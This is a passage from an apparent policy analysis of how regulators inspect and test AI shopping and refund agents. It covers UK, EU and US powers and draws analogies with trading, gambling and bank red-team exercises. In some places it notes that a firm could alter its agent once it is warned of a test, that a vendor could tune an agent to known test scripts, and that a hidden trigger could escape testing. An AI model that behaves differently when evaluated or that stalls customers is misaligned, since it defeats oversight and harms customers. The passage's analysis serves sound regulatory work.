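This makes covert testing much more practical. If an auditor shows that the agent denied a customer her refund, the CMA can hold the retailer responsible without knowing whether the retailer's instructions or the vendor's model caused the denial. The cause may still affect the size of the fine.

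Under the guidance, a retailer may also be breaking the law if a third party provides its agent and the retailer doesn't check that the third party has taken appropriate steps to train the agent to comply. A sensible retailer would therefore want a contract that entitles it to test results, logs, notice of updates, and compensation if the vendor's mistake leads to a fine. A small shop may have to accept a large vendor's terms and can't examine the model, but it can run the kettle test through its own chat window, and its customers are even less able to protect themselves.

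Holding retailers responsible is less efficient when fifty of them rent the same faulty agent. The CMA could act against each one, but a single repair by the vendor would help all their customers. The EU's AI Act puts more duties directly on the "provider", which is usually the vendor. However, a retailer that has an agent developed and puts it into service under its own name can itself be the provider. An auditor testing an EU shop's agent should therefore find out who developed it and whose name it carries before deciding where to send the transcript.

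## Legal powers to inspect algorithms and require tests

Some laws let an authority order a firm to allow inspection of its system, so the authority doesn't always have to pose as a customer. The order alerts the firm, but the authority may get logs, instructions or a working copy of the system, and can sometimes help choose which tests to run. The laws differ most in whether the authority can see the system running or only read about it.

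### Ofcom's power to watch a test

The closest fit in current law is section 100 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom may require an online service to "obtain or generate information", including by running a test. It may also require the service to let an authorised person watch remotely, in real time, as the test produces results or as an algorithm runs as usual.

Suppose a shopping agent that searches many retailers' sites counts as a search engine, as the DRCF thought one might. If Ofcom suspected that the agent was showing children material about self-harm, it could require the company to set up 200 accounts for invented 13-year-olds, ask the agent a list of questions from each one, and stream the replies to an official. Section 100 doesn't mention simulated users, but a test with them fits its wording.

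The power covers only online safety, so Ofcom couldn't use it to investigate late refunds. Any demand must be proportionate, and Ofcom must say why it wants the information. It must also give at least seven days' notice of a remote viewing, which is long enough for a company to adjust its agent, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to run differently in laboratory tests. The notice probably needn't include the questions, though. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager, who may be prosecuted if the company doesn't comply.

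Ofcom has pointed out that it has no equivalent powers in the other areas it regulates. There is no known public example of a remote viewing, but Ofcom does use its ordinary information notices, and in 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring them. *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* explains when Ofcom might use each power but doesn't bind the regulator.

The CMA has a similar power under section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It can require certain very powerful technology firms to perform a specified test, or to vary their usual conduct so that it can observe the effects. By the end of 2025, only Google and Apple had the status that makes a firm subject to this power, so the CMA can't use it on an ordinary retailer.

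### Access to algorithms under EU platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 69, Commission inspectors can enter a company's premises and require it to explain its algorithms and data handling. Article 72 lets the Commission order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them as part of routine monitoring, without an inspection. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces both articles.

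The Digital Markets Act covers the largest "gatekeeper" companies. Article 21 lets the Commission demand access to data and algorithms, and information about testing. Article 23 lets officials require explanations and access to algorithms during inspections (Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*).

These articles don't specify whether "access to an algorithm" means reading its code, querying a live interface or running a private copy. They also don't expressly let the Commission make a company run a new test, but Commission staff could run their own if they had a working interface. In January 2025 the Commission asked the social network X for access to some of its technical interfaces and for internal documents about how it recommends posts. It also ordered X to keep records of changes to its algorithms until the end of the year. A similar order would be very useful for testing agents, because an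 authority that finds a fault often needs to know what the agent was like months earlier.

### Inspection and testing under the AI Act

Article 74 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives national authorities full access to a provider's documentation for a high-risk system and to the data used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient.

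Article 77 contains the clearest power to order a test, but few authorities can start the process. If a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can't tell from the documents whether a system has broken the law, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. For example, an equality body could request a paired test if it suspected that a lending agent treated Spanish speakers worse. But refund agents are not normally high-risk, and most rules for high-risk systems now apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, according to the 2026 amendments reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology.

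The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models that vendors rent out. *Article 92* (European Commission) allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information its provider supplied isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow the Commission much more access than a chat window gives. They took effect on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a conversation. It can have all the access that the provider's own employees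 have. When it chooses an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This can keep their scripts secret after use, which a mystery shopper cannot do.

An Article 92 evaluation, however, examines the model, not the retailer's agent. It might show that a model readily stalls customers when its instructions mention saving money, but not that a particular retailer has given it such instructions. The amended Articles 75 and 75a let the AI Office investigate AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large platforms, with some exceptions. The office can order access to these systems, ask for explanations, inspect premises and make a company keep data. It can fine a company that refuses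 to submit to an investigation up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

So far the AI Office is known mainly for requesting information from AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls these requests the foundation of the office's enforcement work, because it needs the answers before it can decide whether to evaluate a model. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that requests about safety, security and copyright went to more than 30 companies on 1 September. Later that month a Commission spokesman said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Stan (2026),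 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when its powers began.

| Power | What the authority may demand | Does anyone run the system? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act, section 100 | Tests, and a live view of results and algorithms | Yes, the company does while Ofcom watches | Many information notices, but no known remote viewing |
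| Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 | Access to algorithms and databases, with explanations | Possibly, depending on the access ordered | The 2025 demands to X |
| Digital Markets Act, Articles 21 and 23 | Much the same, plus information about testing | Possibly | No known test of this kind |
| AI Act, Articles 74 and 77 | Documents and data, then testing or source code if these aren't enough | Only if the documents leave doubt | Little to apply to before December 2027 |
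| AI Act, Article 92 | Anything from a chat interface to the weights | Yes, the Commission or its experts do | Information requests, but no known completed evaluation |

### Trading algorithms in a simulated market

Financial regulators have required tests against simulated conditions for years. Under EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that lets algorithms place orders on exchanges must test each algorithm in an environment separate from the live market before first using it or substantially updating it. The firm must check that the algorithm behaves as intended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when the market is under stress.

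A conformance test checks only that the firm's system communicates properly with the exchange's. The firm sends orders to the exchange's test system and checks that both sides process them correctly. An algorithm could pass and still manipulate prices, so a companion regulation requires exchanges to offer members a way to test for disorderly trading, such as a simulator that reproduces the real market as closely as possible. Members must certify that they have tested their algorithms, but they do not have to use the exchange's method.

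The rules also require a yearly stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Under a similar rule, a retailer whose agent had never handled more than 900 chats an hour would have to test it at 1,800. The test might well show what happens to customers who ask to speak to a person on the busiest day of the year.

Firms do nearly all this testing themselves. A regulator can ask a firm to describe its strategies, risk controls and tests, but it usually sees only a record of the tests. There is little public evidence of how many harmful algorithms the simulators catch. Replayed past orders also don't react to what the algorithm does, a weakness shared by the simulated rivals used to test pricing agents.

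The most useful rules for AI agents may be the ones that apply after the test. A trading firm must limit the value and number of a new algorithm's orders when it is first released, and must be able to cancel all the firm's outstanding orders at once. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, showed why these rules matter in 2012, when it installed new software on seven of its eight servers and old code on the eighth sent millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No test of the new software alone would have found the fault. A retailer could start a new agent on 1% of its chats, cap the refunds the agent can issue, and keep a switch that sends every customer to staff.

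### Gambling machines and approved copies

Gambling regulators come closer to approving the product itself. In many places a manufacturer must submit a new machine to a laboratory, along with its source code and the mathematics of the game. The laboratory tests the random number generator, simulates play, and compares the payouts with the advertised return. It then records a digital fingerprint of the approved software. Inspectors can compare this with the fingerprint of the software on a casino machine, and the two won't match if even one character of the program has changed.

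The amount of simulated play can be enormous. To measure the average payout to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the laboratory needs about

n = (1.96 × σ / m)²

spins, where σ is the standard deviation of the payout from one spin. If σ is £5 for a £1 spin and the laboratory wants to be within half a penny, n is about 3.8 million. A computer can simulate this cheaply, and the laboratory can usually calculate the return from the rules of the game anyway. Nobody can run 3.8 million handover tests with real staff, and a language model has no table of payouts from which to calculate how often it will stall a customer.

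Simulated play can also miss a hidden trigger. Eddie Tipton, who ran information security for an association of American state lotteries, secretly programmed its number generators to produce predictable draws on three dates a year if certain other conditions were met. He and his associates collected several jackpots before investigators caught him. On any other date, millions of test draws would have looked random. A laboratory that reads the source code has a fair chance of spotting such a trigger, but nobody can read a language model's weights in the same way.

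### Attacks that banks order on themselves

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required larger banks and other important financial firms to undergo realistic hacking exercises, normally at least once every three years. The authorities decide which firms must take part. Specialists first study who might attack the firm and how, then a red team attacks its live systems for at least 12 weeks.

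Only a small control team at the bank knows about the exercise, so the staff who defend the systems react as they would to real criminals. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password, so they can test the next line of defence. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the exercise together, and the bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and its plan for repairs.

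This would suit AI agents well. The retailer's lawyers could agree to a test without telling the people who run its agent. If a fraud filter blocked the simulated customer, the lawyers could unblock the account, and the auditor would record that they had intervened. The auditor could test the live service without the legal doubts about a covert purchase, and could ask for the logs at the end.

The retailer's motive is the weak point. A bank wants to find the holes in its defences because a thief would rob the bank as well as its customers. A retailer may profit when customers give up on refunds, so its control team has a reason to warn colleagues about the test. An authority could check for this by running a few covert tests of its own in the following months and comparing the results.

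Authorities rarely publish what these attacks find at a particular bank, because criminals could exploit the weaknesses. The Bank of England runs an older scheme called CBEST and publishes the most common weaknesses without naming firms. A consumer authority could also publish the most common problems, but it should usually name a retailer that has broken the law, since criminals can't exploit a stalled refund.

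### When the product changes every week

Laboratory approval works for gambling machines because an approved machine stays the same until someone changes it, but many AI agents change often. If approval took six weeks and a vendor updated its agent weekly, the approved version would always be six versions behind the latest. Customers would also have to wait for repairs, which would be unreasonable if the agent was giving out people's addresses.

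A certificate that covers later versions, on the other hand, may cover a faulty one. If each weekly update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of a year's 52 updates does so is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. A yearly certificate would probably cover a faulty version before it expired. Under a three-year cycle like the banks', there would be about 156 updates between tests. Such a long gap matters less for a bank because the exercise tests its staff and defences as well as its software.

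One solution is to follow the trading rules, which require a new test only after a substantial update. Regulators would still have to define "substantial" for a language model. The size of the change is a poor guide, since a slightly different prompt noticeably changed prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment. A better rule might cover any change to the model, instructions or tools, but require only a short automatic test for most of them. The vendor would run a few hundred scripted chats before each release, and a marked rise in failures would trigger a full test.

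A vendor could tune its agent to those scripts, so the authority would still need surprise tests with new ones. It should also require the vendor to keep old versions in working order, say for a year. Then if a customer complains in June about a chat in March, the authority can test the version she dealt with.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that an audit requirement can achieve little when firms decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a ban on using automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor must be independent, but is chosen and paid by the employer or the vendor.

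The main measure is simple. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, and no group has a higher rate, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. Federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although this may expose it to a discrimination claim. The audit normally uses records of real applicants. These are sometimes pooled from several employers, so a vendor's audit may be a poor guide to how the tool behaves at one company.

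Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that largely decide the outcome, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The students therefore couldn't tell whether an employer with no posted audit was breaking the law, had decided that its software fell outside it, or used no such software. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

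The city's enforcement was also poor. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Although these violations were not proven, differences of opinion are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

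The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the inaccurate reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). His staff checked the complaints system with a sort of mystery shopping, calling the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of his recommendations.

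More mystery shopping wouldn't have solved the main problem, because an investigator who applies for a job can see that the employer gave no notice but usually can't tell whether software read her application. City officials had the same trouble with employers that didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A customer service agent is much easier to find because it answers the customer. For hiring tools, the city would do better to ask employers which ones they use, penalize false answers, and then test some of those tools itself.

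### The White House Accord

American federal policy currently relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company is to set up four layers of checks for the most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the other three.

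The first deadlines were set on 3 December, when each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December could also start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against.

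The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Its controls target dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so an auditor could approve a company's arrangements without checking how its model treats a customer with a faulty product.

It has one advantage over Local Law 144: everyone knows which six companies signed, so a company that has hired no auditor by January will find this hard to hide. But the companies choose their own auditors, as New York's employers do, and may give them narrow questions. A more demanding scheme would need an act of Congress. In September, Mills reports, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill, not yet passed, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per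 day.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Firms have good reason to worry about trade secrets when an authority asks for weights or source code, which a rival could copy. They have much less reason to object to a test of behaviour, since anyone who chats with the agent can already see how it behaves. The agent's instructions fall in between. They may contain months of careful work, but some lines, such as one telling the agent to offer vouchers before refunds, are secret mainly because they would embarrass the retailer.

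EU law protects companies' secrets partly by having regulators request source code last and partly by limiting who can see confidential material. If a company facing a fine under the new evaluation rules asks to see evidence that contains another firm's secrets, the Commission can show the full documents only to outside lawyers and technical experts whom the company has named in advance. They must not share the documents with anyone, including their client. A regulator could use the same arrangement to let a retailer's expert check an auditor's secret scripts.

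The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally bars each country from demanding source code as a condition of selling software from the other two. Regulators that need the code for a specific investigation or inspection are exempt. An authority that suspected one vendor could probably rely on that exemption, but a rule that vendors must submit every agent's code before sale, as makers of gambling machines do, would be harder to defend.

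Security is a stronger objection to giving a regulator a copy of a valuable model than to some other kinds of access, because the copy gives thieves a second place to steal the model from. The regulator could instead examine the model on the provider's own servers, or watch remotely as Ofcom can. The Commission's outside experts must also maintain proper security. The power to switch off logging carries its own risk, because a provider that can't see what the evaluators are doing can't tell whether someone has stolen an evaluator's password. The rules allow logging to be switched off only as far as the evaluation requires. It might be safer to let an independent third party keep the logs and show them to the provider afterwards.

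A small shop can't afford anything like a bank's 12-week exercise, and it would be unreasonable to require one. The EU rules exempt the smallest financial firms, and Ofcom's demands must be proportionate. Under the AI Act's amendments, the AI Office can recover the full cost of its supervision from companies that break the rules, which seems fairer than charging everyone. But the authority has to pay up front, and a retailer that passes still loses the staff time it spent on the test.

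Shops that rent the same agent could share much of the cost of testing it. The vendor would pay for one thorough test with typical instructions, and each shop would run a few dozen chats to check its own instructions, order system and handovers. A shop that told its agent to push vouchers, or otherwise changed the vendor's settings significantly, would need a longer test and should pay for it.
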